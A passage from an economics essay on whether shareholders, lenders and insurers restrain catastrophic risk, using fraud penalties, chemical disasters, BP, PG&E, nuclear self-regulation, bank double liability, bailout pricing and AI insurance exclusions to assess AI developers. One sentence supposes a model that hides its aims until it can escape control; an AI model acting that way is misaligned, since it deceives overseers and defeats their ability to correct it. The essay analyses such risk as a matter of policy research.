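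Fraud, by contrast, does great damage to a company's reputation. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) found that when companies were caught publishing false accounts, lost reputation made up about two thirds of the fall in their value. About a quarter was the correction of the inflated share price, and about 9 percent was for legal penalties. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) found the same divide within one set of British cases, in which regulators had announced penalties against financial companies. Misconduct against customers or investors led to reputational losses of almost nine times the fine, while misconduct against third parties led to no measurable loss.

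| Wrongdoing that brings a $100 million legal penalty | Approximate reputational loss |
|---|---|
| False accounts | $750 million |
| Misconduct against a British financial company's customers or investors | $900 million |
| Misconduct by such a company against third parties | None detected |
| Breaking environmental rules | None detected |

Cheated investors demand a higher return next time, and cheated customers buy elsewhere. Strangers harmed by a company can't penalize it in these ways because they weren't doing business with it. Customers could boycott a polluter on the strangers' behalf, but these results suggest that few do so for long.

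The earlier formula for owners' losses counted only the legal bill. This would seriously understate the losses from a model that corrupted its users' accounts, because customers would leave, but it may be about right for a model that helped someone attack the public. In that case, if a court would charge the developer for half of the harm, the market will not impose the other half on its owners. *CEJS Fellowship Summary* (Wehrly) points out that deterrence has to rely more on legal penalties when reputational penalties are small. But even legal penalties may be a poor guide for managers, since *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Lott, Karpoff and Rankine, 1999) could explain very little of why some violators paid so much more than others.

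Most environmental violations are minor, however, and a catastrophe might provoke a reaction that a leaking pipe does not.

### Explosions and the Bhopal disaster

*How does the stock market respond to chemical disasters?* (Capelle-Blancard and Laguna, 2010) examined 64 explosions at chemical plants and refineries between 1990 and 2005. Half killed or seriously injured someone, and a quarter released toxic substances. The companies lost an average of 1.3 percent of their market value over two days. For a company worth $50 billion, that is $650 million. If the company had a 2 percent chance of such an explosion each year, eliminating that risk would be worth $13 million a year to its owners.

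The losses grew with the damage. *How does the stock market respond to petrochemical disasters?* (Laguna and Capelle-Blancard, 2010), a column about the research, reports that each death or serious injury was associated with an extra loss of $164 million, and a toxic release with about $1 billion. Companies with poor safety records lost more. After six months, the shares of companies that had released toxic substances were a further 12 percent behind, perhaps because investors needed time to work out the legal consequences. Investors therefore do react to harm outside the factory, but they seem to be estimating how much the company will have to pay for it.

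The worst chemical accident in history fits this reading. In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked toxic gas that killed thousands of people. After allowing for market movements, shares in its American majority owner, Union Carbide, lost about 30 percent of their value in the first month, or roughly $1 billion. India sued for $3.3 billion, but an American judge sent the case to the Indian courts, and Union Carbide settled for $470 million in 1989. Its share price rose on the news. More than half a million people eventually received compensation, so the settlement averaged less than $1,000 each.

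Other chemical companies' shares also fell after Bhopal. In a 1994 study of 47 of them, Walter Blacconiere and Dennis Patten found that shares fell less at companies that had already told investors more about their environmental costs. Investors seem to have expected stricter regulation, and it came in a 1986 law that made American plants publish their toxic releases.

The industry also started a voluntary safety and environmental program called Responsible Care. In two studies published in 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that joining it cut accidents at American plants by about two thirds but raised pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16 percent. Members became more careful about the accidents that could cost them money. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and makes the news, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbors.

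### BP's many warnings

BP had many chances to learn from accidents before the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 workers. Its Grangemouth refinery in Scotland had three dangerous accidents within two weeks in 2000. A corroded gas line ruptured on one of its North Sea platforms in 2003, and an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005. In 2006, its neglected pipelines in Alaska leaked more than 200,000 gallons of oil.

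These accidents did not lead investors to force a change. *Changing Business as Usual* describes managers who cut the Texas City refinery's budget by 25 percent in 1999 and asked for another 25 percent cut in 2005, while much of its equipment was in disrepair. BP measured safety mainly by counting injuries to individual workers. Those had fallen by about three quarters in ten years, along with spills, but a company can prevent nearly all slips and falls and still have a corroded pipe that could cause an explosion.

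BP's shares fell slowly at first after the Deepwater Horizon accident. The abnormal loss was about 6 percent in the first week, and most of the fall came after April 28, when President Obama made clear that BP would pay for the cleanup. According to the Open University, the shares fell from 650 pence in March to 300 pence in June, then recovered to 476 pence by January 2012. With nearly 19 billion shares, the remaining loss in market value was about $50 billion. BP's *Annual Financial Report* shows a charge of $40.9 billion for the spill in 2010 and a credit of $3.7 billion in 2011, and RepRisk, a data company, put the total above $60 billion by mid-2016. The lasting loss in market value was comparable to the cost of the spill, although other factors also affected the share price.

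*Penalties for industrial accidents* (McGuire, Holtmaat and Prakash, 2022) compared BP with a weighted blend of other companies that had tracked it closely before the spill. BP's public reputation score in YouGov surveys fell to about half of what the comparison predicted and was still that low at the end of 2017. Yet the study found no significant effect on BP's stock returns in the medium or long term, according to PLOS's *2010 Deepwater Horizon accident did not harm BP's long-term stock market returns* (2022). Shareholders can earn normal returns after an accident without recovering their initial loss, because shares that halve and then follow the market are still worth half of what they would have been. But years of public anger appear to have cost BP's shareholders little more. This is the best evidence that the pattern in ordinary pollution cases also holds for a catastrophe.

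BP did become safer. Its most serious leaks and fires, which the industry calls tier 1 events, fell from 74 in 2011 to five in 2025. Part of the decline came from BP getting smaller, since it sold its Texas City refinery and many other assets to pay for the spill. New regulations also took effect.

One comparison suggests that regulation affected safety more than share prices did. From 2004 to 2009, offshore workers in American waters were over four times as likely to die per hour worked as those in European waters, though many of the same companies, with the same share prices, operated in both. *Changing Business as Usual* attributes the gap to differences in safety culture and regulation. American regulators relied heavily on standards written by the industry's lobby group.

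### PG&E's two bankruptcies

California holds utilities liable for nearly all the damage from fires that their equipment starts, even if they were not negligent. After a series of deadly fires in 2017 and the Camp Fire of November 2018, which killed 85 people, the Californian utility PG&E estimated that it could owe $30 billion. Legal liability can explain almost all of the fall in PG&E's market value, from about $36 billion before the fires to about $4 billion in January 2019, when it filed for bankruptcy.

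PG&E had gone bankrupt once before, in 2001, because it was buying electricity for far more than regulators let it charge. Shareholders kept their shares both times, although the second bankruptcy greatly diluted them. PG&E did not replace the worn, century-old hook that broke and started the Camp Fire, despite the first bankruptcy, a $1.6 billion penalty in 2015 for a gas explosion, and a sharp fall in its share price after the 2017 fires, a year before the hook broke.

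The victims' settlement was nominally worth $13.5 billion, but half of it was in PG&E shares, so people who had lost their homes depended on the share price of the company responsible. Their trust fund eventually paid roughly 70 percent of what it decided they were owed.

PG&E's safety improved slowly. Its equipment started a fire that killed four people in 2020 and another that burned nearly a million acres in 2021. The company then set its lines to cut the power within a tenth of a second of a fault, and reported that fires on those lines fell by about two thirds in 2022. By then a state law had tied its access to a new wildfire fund to an annual safety certificate. The episode suggests that full liability can push a company to work on safety, but that improvement can take years even when the company's survival depends on it.

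### How nuclear operators came to police each other

The most impressive safety improvement came in nuclear power, where investors could not tell how safe each company was. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Almost no radiation escaped, and insurance covered the public's claims, but the owner lost a reactor, faced a cleanup costing about $1 billion, and stopped paying dividends within a year. A valve had stuck open. A similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant in 1977, but nobody had passed on the warning.

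Other operators realized that an accident at any plant could close all of them. Bill Lee, the president of Duke Power, said they were "held hostage by the performance of the weakest among us" (NEI Insight, 1999). The writer Jack Devanney adds that they also had a financial reason to act, because federal law had in effect made them each other's insurers. Within nine months, the operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

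By 2010 INPO was sending a team of about 20 inspectors, many of whom worked at other plants, to each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. Each site received a grade from 1 to 5, and once a year INPO's president met privately with the 26 chief executives and revealed everyone's grades. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A 5 meant closing the plant, and no plant had received one since the late 1980s.

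Operators faced financial and regulatory pressure as well as embarrassment. Their joint insurer for damage to their own plants charged less for better grades and required members to belong to INPO or prove that they had equally good oversight. INPO could also go to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could close a plant. INPO went to the commission over the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where inspectors had found employees asleep on the job. The commission ordered a shutdown, INPO attacked the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

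American nuclear plants now have far fewer emergency shutdowns than in the 1980s, and none has had a meltdown since Three Mile Island. The regulator also tightened its rules after the accident, so the improvement isn't all due to INPO. The Union of Concerned Scientists has also questioned whether an inspector paid by the industry can be impartial. Still, the discipline worked, and share prices had little to do with it. INPO keeps its grades secret from investors. Its former president, James Ellis, has listed confidentiality, along with insurance rates and industry pressure, as a way of holding operators to account. Managers may admit more to inspectors if a bad report won't hurt the share price, which is a reason to doubt that AI companies should disclose every safety problem to investors immediately.

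The oil spill commission wanted a similar institute for offshore drilling and insisted that it be separate from the industry's lobby group, the American Petroleum Institute. In 2011 the industry created one inside the lobby group. Oil companies may have felt less threatened by each other's accidents, since PLOS reports that the BP spill did no lasting damage to other oil companies' reputations or stock returns. Chemical companies have more to fear from a rival's accident. *Stock Market Reactions to Industrial Disasters* (2018), a student thesis covering 58 explosions in the United States, found that competitors' shares also fell, on average.

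### Does AI meet the conditions?

In these cases, financial losses led companies to improve safety when people could see the accident, investigators could establish who was at fault, the law made the company pay, smaller failures had shown what needed fixing, and the company survived to fix it. These conditions make discipline possible but don't guarantee it. BP arguably met all of them by 2005, yet it changed only after a far worse disaster. Some of the conditions hold for some kinds of AI harm.

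A plane crash is on the news within an hour. When an AI agent deletes a company's records, the damage is nearly as obvious, at least to the company. But if a model helps a criminal design a pathogen, the developer may be the only one able to find the conversation, and finding it would expose the developer to a lawsuit.

Fault is even harder for investors to determine. *The Impact of Industrial Incidents on Stock Market Volatility* notes that share prices generally fall further at the companies most directly involved in an accident, but investors must first know which companies those are. Even in aviation, which has flight recorders and independent investigators with legal powers, investors didn't blame Boeing's software until after a second crash. AI developers have mostly investigated their own incidents so far, and often can't explain why a model did what it did.

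The share of the harm that the law makes a company pay for matters most for AI, because the market seems to add no penalty of its own when the victims are strangers to the company. A government ban may be an exception. McDonnell Douglas and the nuclear operators had more to fear from a grounding or a shutdown than from lawsuits, and a highly valued AI company would lose an enormous amount if a government halted its business. Investors therefore have a reason to worry about accidents that could provoke a ban, even if no court would ever award damages. The threat is weaker if a ban would hit every developer equally, because the careless company would then bear only part of the loss it caused.

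AI will probably produce many small failures that developers can learn from. Suppose a developer has a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe each year and a 10 percent chance of a smaller accident with the same cause. It would wait ten years, on average, for its first warning. Five such developers that shared their accident reports would get one every two years. That is a good argument for an AI version of INPO, but AI developers differ from nuclear operators. Nuclear operators were mostly local monopolies that could share secrets without losing customers, and they ran a small number of reactor designs for decades. AI developers compete for the same customers and replace their models every few months, so a lesson may be out of date before it has spread. They could also repeat BP's mistake by tracking everyday errors, such as rude or inaccurate answers, that are little help in estimating the chance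 of a disaster. A model that hid its aims until it could escape control would give no useful warning.

No company would survive human extinction, and it is doubtful that one would survive a disaster whose damages exceeded its value. PG&E kept operating through bankruptcy because California needed its power lines, but a bankrupt AI developer's customers could move to a rival within days, and its researchers could follow. The researchers would bring some of the lessons with them, but their new managers and shareholders would not have borne the losses from the accident.

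## Did shareholders and lenders restrain risk-taking at banks?

Airlines and oil companies have accidents often enough for investors to learn something about each company. Banks are harder to judge, which makes them more like AI developers. A badly run bank can make good profits for a decade, until a recession ruins it and many others at the same time. Outsiders then share the losses, as depositors lose savings, sound businesses lose credit, and taxpayers often pay to resolve the failures. American law also used to require some bank shareholders, but not others, to pay extra when their bank failed, so economists can compare the two groups.

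### Shareholders who had to pay twice

Until the 1930s, most American bank shareholders faced double liability. If a bank failed and couldn't repay its creditors, each shareholder could owe a further sum, up to the par value of their shares. (Par value is the amount printed on the share, often $100, and the market price may be much higher.) Congress applied this rule to every bank with a federal charter in the 1860s, and each state made its own rules for the banks it chartered. In 1910, 31 states had double liability, Colorado had triple liability and California had no limit at all, according to Mitchener and Richardson (2013), in *Does “Skin in the Game” Reduce Risk Taking?*

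Suppose a bank has lent out $100, of which $10 came from shareholders at par and $90 from depositors. It can switch to riskier loans with a 92 percent chance of earning an extra $1 and an 8 percent chance of losing $20. With ordinary limited liability, the shareholders can lose only their $10, so they gain 12 cents on average by switching. With double liability, they must also cover the other $10 of the loss, so they lose 68 cents on average.

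Shareholders of national banks faced a real threat of having to pay if their bank failed. Between 1865 and 1934, federal enforcement collected $68.4 million from them, about 28 percent of what creditors lost at failed national banks. Many of the shareholders who paid also ran the banks, because the law required directors to own shares.

### Banks with more at stake took fewer risks

*The impact of contingent liability on commercial bank risk taking* (Esty, 1998) compares banks from 1900 to 1915 under different liability rules, including limited liability in Missouri and unlimited liability in California. Banks under stricter rules held a smaller proportion of risky assets, and their asset and share values fluctuated less. They were also less likely to add risky assets after losing money, when shareholders have little left to lose and are most tempted to gamble.

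The best evidence about individual bankers comes from marriage law, because differences between states might have causes other than the liability rule. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) studies New England between 1867 and 1880, when new laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors. The laws covered only new marriages, so two bankers in the same town could have different amounts to lose depending on when they married. Banks whose managers married after the change borrowed more, were slower to admit losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were largest where the law had shielded the most wealth. Anderson and Choi similarly found that in the Panic of 1893, banks whose presidents had more personal liability managed risk more conservatively and were less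 likely to fail.

The evidence is less consistent about whether liability helped in the worst crises. Grossman (2001), in *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking*, compared states from 1892 to 1930 and found that double liability reduced risk-taking but did not guarantee stability when distress was widespread. States with double liability had fewer bank failures in normal times but more during crises, particularly in 1930. These state-level comparisons can mislead, because a collapse in crop prices would ruin banks in a farming state whatever their shareholders owed.

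*Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021) dealt with this problem by comparing about 4,200 banks of similar size during the Great Depression, in neighboring states, or parts of states, that shared a Federal Reserve district. Federally chartered banks had double liability everywhere, so they provided a check on local conditions. Banks with limited liability got into serious trouble 29 percent more often. They were 20 percent more likely to close permanently and 69 percent more likely to be taken over, a common way to deal with a failing bank.

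Shareholders paid their extra money only after a bank had failed, so the payments could not have kept it open. The threat of paying must have changed somebody's behavior beforehand. Yet in 1928 the banks with limited liability had no more debt and no less cash than the others. Aldunate and colleagues suggest that the limited-liability banks made riskier loans, or took more risks once they began losing money. Neither would have been obvious to an outsider reading the accounts, just as an outsider can't easily see which tests an AI developer has skipped.

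Anderson, Barth and Choi (2018) are more skeptical in *Reducing Moral Hazard at the Expense of Market Discipline*. They compared banks in New York, which had double liability, with banks in New Jersey, which did not. They too found no difference in cash or capital before the Depression. Once it began, the New Jersey banks lost an extra 2.75 percent of their deposits every six months. They argue that double liability makes shareholders more careful but leads depositors to watch the bank less closely, because depositors expect shareholders to cover their losses.

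I give more weight to the study of bank failures, because cash and capital are poor measures of the quality of a bank's loans. The objection about depositors also matters less for AI. People who might die in an engineered pandemic have no deposits to withdraw from the developer, so promising them compensation can't make them police it less.

### Why double liability disappeared

The Depression brought an end to double liability. Mitchener and Richardson explain that many shareholders were already in financial trouble when they were asked to pay, and that shareholders of national banks never paid more than about half of what the law allowed. Share ownership had also spread during the boom of the 1920s. Some of those who now owed money had inherited their shares or bought them in the excitement, and had no say in how the bank was run. Struggling banks needed to sell new shares, but few investors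 wanted shares that could cost them more than they had paid.

In 1933 Congress removed double liability from newly issued shares in national banks and created federal deposit insurance, which made the shareholders' guarantee seem unnecessary. It later let those banks end double liability on all their shares from July 1937, and many large banks did so on the first possible day. Wilson and Kane (1996), in *The Demise of Double Liability as an Optimal Contract for Large-Bank Stockholders*, argue that the guarantee had survived because it suited both owners and creditors, and ended when it no longer did. The legal scholars Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller think that ending it was a mistake made for political reasons. Macey has since written a modern proposal with Romano and Enriques, *Extended Shareholder Liability for Systemically Important Financial Institutions*.

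A similar rule could change an AI company's decisions. The $1.5 trillion company in the earlier example refused a $20 billion precaution against a 1 percent chance of a $5 trillion disaster, because the precaution reduced its owners' expected losses by only $15 billion. If the owners could also be charged an amount equal to what their shares had been worth, they would have to pay the full legal bill of $2.5 trillion. The precaution would then reduce their expected losses by $25 billion, so they would buy it. The rule would have to use the market price of the shares, since modern companies usually set par value at a fraction of a cent. It would not change decisions about extinction risk, because nobody would be left to collect.

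Collecting would be difficult after a smaller disaster too. Millions of people now own small stakes in AI companies through index funds but have no influence over them, much like the new bank shareholders of the 1920s. The founders have influence, but most of their wealth may be in the same shares. Each Anthropic founder's stock was worth $19 billion in late November. If the company collapsed and a founder owed that much on top of the lost shares, the $280 million from selling shares in the offering would cover less than 2 percent of the debt. Some founders might also protect their money by moving it to a relative or a trust, as the New England laws let bankers protect theirs through marriage.

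### Lenders and the promise of a rescue

Lenders should dislike risk more than shareholders do. A bondholder receives only the promised interest however well the bank does, but may lose nearly everything if it fails. Economists have been especially interested in subordinated bonds, which a failing bank repays only after its depositors and most of its other creditors. The yields on these bonds should therefore be a sensitive measure of the bank's risk, unless investors expect the government to repay the bonds.

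The extra yield that lenders need to cover their expected losses is roughly

extra yield = f × L × (1 − g)

where f is the annual chance that the bank fails, L is the share of their money they would then lose, and g is the chance that the government rescues them. The table assumes that lenders would lose 80 percent without a rescue.

| Annual chance of failure | Extra yield, no rescue expected | Extra yield, 90% chance of rescue |
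|---|---|---|
| Careful bank, 1% | 0.8 points | 0.08 points |
| Careless bank, 4% | 3.2 points | 0.32 points |

A careless bank with $10 billion of these bonds pays $240 million a year more than a careful one if lenders expect no rescue. The difference falls to $24 million if they expect a rescue nine times out of ten.

In 1984, the US government saved Continental Illinois by putting $1 billion into its parent company, which protected the parent's bondholders. Studies of bond yields from around that time found no significant link between a bank's yield and the risks in its accounts. Toward the end of the decade, regulators began to let bondholders in some failing banking groups lose money. Flannery and Sorescu (1996), in *Evidence of Bank Market Discipline in Subordinated Debenture Yields*, followed yields from 1983 to 1991 and concluded that investors had responded rationally to these changes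 in policy, distinguishing risky banks from safer ones when their own money was in danger.

Flannery and Sorescu caution that their evidence doesn't show that lenders can control a bank. Lenders can charge a riskier bank a higher yield, but its managers may pay it if the risky loans earn more. The episode is still encouraging for anyone who wants markets to price AI risk, because it suggests that a weak price signal can become stronger within a few years if the government stops protecting investors.

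### Executives who lost fortunes in 2008

*Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2009) found that banks whose chief executives' incentives had been closer to those of shareholders did no better in the 2008 financial crisis, and there is some evidence that they did worse. Banks that had relied more heavily on stock options or cash bonuses didn't do worse. The paper tested a view many people held after the crisis, that bankers' pay was to blame and executives would have been more careful if they had owned more of their banks.

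The chief executives lost enormous sums because they had not sold their shares before the crash. James Cayne, who led Bear Stearns until January 2008, owned a stake that had once been worth about $1 billion and sold it that March for about $61 million. Someone who foresaw the crash would have sold much sooner, which suggests that the bankers misjudged the danger. A large stake can't make people avoid a danger they don't see, so it could not have restrained them.

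But executives can lose a fortune when their bank fails and still come out far ahead. Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) calculated in *The Wages of Failure* that the top five executives at Bear Stearns received about $1.4 billion from cash bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008, and the top five at Lehman Brothers received about $1 billion. Both sums were larger than the value of the shares the executives held at the start of the period, and nobody made them return the bonuses.

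The two studies are compatible. Fahlenbrach and Stulz examined which of many banks did well in the crisis, while Bebchuk and colleagues examined whether the executives of two failed banks had been ruined. Executives who have already taken money out can bear a later loss more easily, but that doesn't prove they knowingly gambled. AI founders who have sold shares are in a similar position. The proceeds are a tiny part of their wealth now, but could be most of what they had left if the stock became worthless.

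Few bank executives in 2006 publicly warned that their business might wreck the economy, whereas Anthropic's chief executive has put the chance of AI going catastrophically wrong for human civilization at 10 to 25 percent. If AI developers take too much risk, it will be harder to blame that on ignorance of the danger.

### Boards that served shareholders well

*The Credit Crisis around the Globe* (Beltratti and Stulz, 2012) compared the share returns of large banks in many countries from July 2007 to December 2008. Banks with more shareholder-friendly boards had been no less risky than the others before the crisis, and their shares did significantly worse during it. They also cut their lending more once the crisis began, which passed some of the damage on to borrowers.

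In slides from a talk on the research, Stulz (2012) adds that these banks were closer to default in 2006, so a smaller loss would have ruined them. Stulz also points out that there is no theoretical reason to expect a well-governed bank to take less risk. A board that does its job will approve a gamble that is good for shareholders, even if creditors and taxpayers would pay when it failed. Bad luck on bets that had looked worthwhile could partly explain the banks' bad returns in 2008, but not their closeness to default in 2006, which came before the losses.

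Popular reforms, such as giving AI executives more shares or giving shareholders more power over the board, would help when managers neglect a danger to the company itself, but when most of the harm would fall on strangers, they would give managers the shareholders' reasons to accept the risk. The evidence from New England suggests that restraint depends on how much of a loss decision-makers bear, rather than on how closely their interests match the shareholders'.

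### Insurance that was too cheap

Options prices from the crisis show how strongly an expected rescue can distort how markets price the risk of disaster. An investor in 2008 could insure bank shares against a crash by buying a put option (the right to sell at a fixed price) on each bank, or one put on an index of the whole financial sector.

Suppose a sector has two banks whose shares are worth $50 each. A put on one bank lets its owner sell one share of that bank for $40, and the sector put lets its owner sell one share of each bank together for $80.

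| What happens | Share prices afterwards | The two separate puts pay | The sector put pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bank crashes, the other does well | $20 and $60 | $20 | $0 |
| Both crash, no rescue | $20 and $20 | $40 | $40 |
| Both crash, the government saves only one | $10 and $50 | $30 | $20 |

The separate puts always pay at least as much as the sector put, so they should cost at least as much. The price gap should shrink when banks are likely to crash together, because the two kinds of insurance then pay the same. But if investors expect the government to stop a general collapse while letting some banks fail, the sector put loses more value and the gap widens.

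Kelly, Lustig and Van Nieuwerburgh (2016), in *Too-Systemic-to-Fail*, found that the gap between the price of separate puts on banks and the price of a put on the whole sector never exceeded 3.3 cents per dollar insured from 2003 until the crisis. In March 2009 it reached 12.4 cents, making the separate puts 69 percent more expensive than the sector put, even though bank shares had been moving together more closely than ever. The researchers estimate that the expected rescue cut the price of insurance against a sector-wide crash by an average of 73 percent during the crisis, and that the guarantee was worth an average of $282 billion to bank shareholders.

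Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that those two numbers depend heavily on the model, but they also have more direct evidence. The gap grew by an average of 31 percent within five days of government announcements that made a rescue more likely, and shrank by 38 percent after announcements that made one less likely. Technology shares had crashed just as badly between 2000 and 2002, but nobody expected a government rescue then, and no such gap appeared.

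Insurance can therefore get cheaper as the danger rises, because a worse crisis makes a rescue more likely. Anyone who measured risk by the price of the sector put in early 2009 would have badly underestimated it. AI share prices could understate risk for the same reason. In the earlier valuation, a 2 percent annual chance of losing the whole company reduced its value by about 26 percent. If shareholders expected a rescue nine times out of ten, the reduction would be only about 3 percent.

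### Would a government rescue an AI developer?

No AI developer has a public guarantee like the one that protects bank deposits, but it is unclear whether investors expect an unofficial one. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the federal government might back the company's borrowing for chips. She soon withdrew the remark, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers. David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, ruled out a federal bailout and said that if one leading developer failed, others would take its place.

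Sacks's reasoning is fairly convincing if only one company fails. Bank failures are dangerous partly because they can start runs on other banks, while a bankrupt developer's customers could switch to a rival. Promises not to rescue anyone are less convincing. The US government had long said it did not guarantee the debts of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but it rescued both in September 2008. It also bought about a tenth of the struggling chipmaker Intel in August 2025, which shows it will invest in a technology company it considers strategically important.

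A government rescue seems more plausible if the whole AI industry gets into trouble at once. The cloud companies' debts and commitments tie AI to the wider financial system, and a government that would let one developer fail might not risk letting several fail along with their lenders. Kelly and colleagues found a similar pattern for banks, where investors expected help for the sector more than for any single company.

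Researchers could use the same method to test whether investors expect the government to support AI companies in a crash. They would compare the cost of using options to insure individual AI stocks against a crash with the cost of insuring an index of them, and see how the difference changes when officials talk about support. Anthropic had been trading for only about two weeks by early December 2026, so its options have too little history for this test. Researchers shouldn't assume the answer, because the results from 2000 to 2002 show that a technology boom can end in a terrible crash without investors expecting help.

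The reason for the company's collapse would matter too. Voters might accept help for a developer that had run out of cash during a recession, but would probably be much less forgiving if its model had caused thousands of deaths. Even then, a government that depended on the company's systems might want to keep them running. It could take over the company and cancel the existing shares. If investors were sure it would do that, they would still fear a disaster even if they expected a rescue. Investors in 2008 had reason to doubt that a rescue would wipe out shareholders, since the government let Lehman Brothers fail in September and bought shares in the largest surviving banks a month later.

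## Can insurers and bond investors put a price on AI disasters?

A share price reflects the risk of a disaster along with everything else investors think about a company. An insurance premium should be a clearer measure, because an insurer makes money by estimating losses well. Insurers can also refuse to sell a policy until the customer becomes safer, which gives them more leverage than most shareholders. But by late 2026, many insurers were preparing to exclude AI from their policies altogether.

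### What an insurer needs to set a price

Insurers like to have a long record of past losses. Car insurers see millions of crashes a year, but no AI developer has yet caused a catastrophe. If five developers have each operated for four years without one, an annual chance as high as 14 percent per developer is still consistent with that record at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The true chance could also be 0.1 percent. For $1 billion of cover, the average yearly loss would be $140 million at 14 percent and $1 million at 0.1 percent.

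Secrecy can leave even fewer incidents on record. LawAI explains that cyber insurers had this problem because most organizations didn't have to report attacks and kept quiet to protect their reputations.

Insurers also need losses that don't all happen at once. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1 percent chance a year of losing $1 million because an AI agent fails. If the failures are independent, about 100 businesses will make a claim each year, and the total will hardly ever exceed $130 million. If every agent runs on the same model, so one bad update could break them all, the insurer pays nothing in most years but must have $10 billion ready for the worst one. The table assumes that investors want an extra 5 percent a year for capital they keep available.

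| | Independent failures | One failure hits everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly claims | $100 million | $100 million |
| Claims in a very bad year | $130 million | $10 billion |
| Premium for each business | $10,100 | $57,000 |

The average loss is the same, but the premium is more than five times higher. AI looks closer to the second column because a few companies supply the models that most businesses use. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* lists this concentration among the reasons AI agents are becoming harder to insure.

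The third requirement is a limit on claims. An insurer can set one in the policy, but it then has no financial reason to reduce harm beyond that limit, just as shareholders have no financial reason to reduce harm beyond their company's value.

### Insurers back away

Until recently, most business policies didn't mention AI and covered losses from it by default, which the law firm Fenwick calls "silent AI". In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard wording many insurers use, released three clauses that insurers can use to remove that cover. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes one that excludes injuries, property damage and harms such as defamation that arise from generative AI. Another excludes only harms such as defamation, and the third applies to injuries and damage caused by a company's products.

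State regulators have approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI from standard liability policies, according to LaPorte (2026), in *Who’s left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers are among the insurers with approval. Approved insurers may not use the exclusions, however, and policies come up for renewal at different times. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, expects exclusions to appear at the next renewals. Allen worries that businesses without cover will adopt AI more slowly, and proposes four government interventions to build a working market.

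Insurers may be retreating simply because they dislike a risk they can't measure, so the retreat isn't evidence that they expect a catastrophe. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, as seeing "very limited claim activity to date". An exclusion also treats careful and careless companies alike, so neither can save money by becoming safer.

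Exclusions could still indirectly increase the pressure on developers. A hospital whose insurer won't cover AI may ask the developer for an indemnity, which is a promise to pay the hospital's losses. Anthropic has already given some customers indemnities with no upper limit, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). These promises move losses back to the company that can best prevent them, but they do nothing for people who have no contract with the developer.

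AI developers struggle to insure themselves. OpenAI arranged up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic plan to use investor funds to settle multibillion dollar lawsuits*. Accounts of the amount differ, but $300 million is about 0.025 percent of OpenAI's latest valuation. Aon's head of cyber risk, Kevin Kalinich, said the insurance industry did not yet have enough capacity to cover companies that supply models. Anthropic's insurance didn't fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, an ordinary business loss compared with the damage from a pandemic.

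Anthropic's prospectus warned that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Companies have legal reasons to list every danger in a prospectus, but the arithmetic supports this warning. Reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had about $750 billion of capital worldwide in 2025. Spending all of it on one $5 trillion disaster would cover 15 percent of the loss and leave nothing for other disasters, such as hurricanes.

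### Boilers, and why AI may be different

The hope that insurers could make AI safer rests partly on their record with steam boilers. Boilers exploded often in the nineteenth century. In 1865 an explosion on the Mississippi steamboat *Sultana* killed more than 1,100 people, and the following year a group in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. Its engineers examined a boiler before the company would insure it, returned regularly, and told the owner what to repair. For much of its history Hartford spent more on inspections than on claims. Explosions became much rarer, although state laws and better engineering standards also contributed.

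Boilers suited this approach unusually well. An inspector could find corrosion with a hammer and a lamp, and one explosion didn't set off others across the country. Factory owners also wanted the insurance, because an explosion would wreck their own buildings.

Insurers have a further advantage when they cover a whole industry. Suppose a $100 million research program would reduce expected claims by $30 million at each of five AI developers. No developer would pay for it alone, but an insurer that covered all five would save $150 million in claims. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) makes this argument with fire insurance, where protecting one house also protects its neighbors. Trout, who works for an AI insurance start-up, adds that even a crude premium based only on how widely a company deploys its models makes reckless expansion more expensive.

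Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz think such successes are exceptions. In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), they argue that insurers often lack the ability and the incentive to regulate their customers. An insurer that pays to discover a useful precaution can't stop competitors from recommending it too, and a customer who has become safer can switch to a cheaper insurer. Insurers often find it easier to raise everyone's premium, limit the payout or exclude the danger. Insurance may even make customers less careful, since the insurer pays for their mistakes.

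Evidence from the insurance that protects company directors against shareholder lawsuits supports the sceptics. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people throughout that market and found that insurers did very little to monitor how their customers ran their businesses. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff have since applied the sceptics' argument to AI.

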